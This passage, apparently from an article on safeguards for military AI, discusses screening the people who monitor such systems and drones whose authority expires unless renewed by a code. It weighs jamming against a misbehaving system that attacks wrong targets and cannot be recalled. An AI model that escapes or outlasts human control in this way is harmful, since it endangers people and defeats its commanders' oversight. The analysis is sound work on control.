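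The US military already screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wants reliable people to operate and monitor military AI, and expects the program to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. He points to reported cases in which people's behavior changed after they interacted with AI systems. An officer who has come to depend on an AI system might pass every existing test of health and conduct and still be a poor check on it.

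Another safeguard borrowed from nuclear practice is authority that expires. The river system's drones could accept its orders for a fixed period and then stop unless a person sent a new code, as Strategic Air Command's bombers turned back unless they received one. A short period limits how long a misbehaving system can act, but it lets an enemy stop the drones by jamming the radio. If codes lasted ten minutes, half an hour of jamming would stop the force. If they lasted six hours, the force would probably keep fighting through the jamming, but a system that had started attacking the wrong targets would also keep going, and its commander could not call it off until the radio worked again or the codes expired.
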